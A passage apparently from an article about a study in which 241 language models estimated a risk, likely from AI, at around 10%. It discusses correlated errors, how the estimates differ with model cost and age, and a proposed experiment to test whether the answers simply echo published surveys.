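n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten independent estimates. With 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody knows the real correlation of their errors, because nobody knows the true risk, but for models with so much training text in common it is probably high.

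More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Newer models also gave estimates that were closer to one another. Kauk considers the possibility that capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities, which informs their answers. But more capable models may also have learned more from what worried researchers have written, and newer models may share more training text. Each pattern is about as likely under either explanation.

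Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, which is what we would expect if the estimates come mainly from a number in the training text. Kauk suggests testing this by training models on text without any published estimates of the risk and repeating the question. If their answers then varied as widely as the researchers' do, the agreement at 10% would have come from the surveys. If they still clustered near 10%, the surveys could not be the whole explanation, though the models would still share everything else that people have written about AI.
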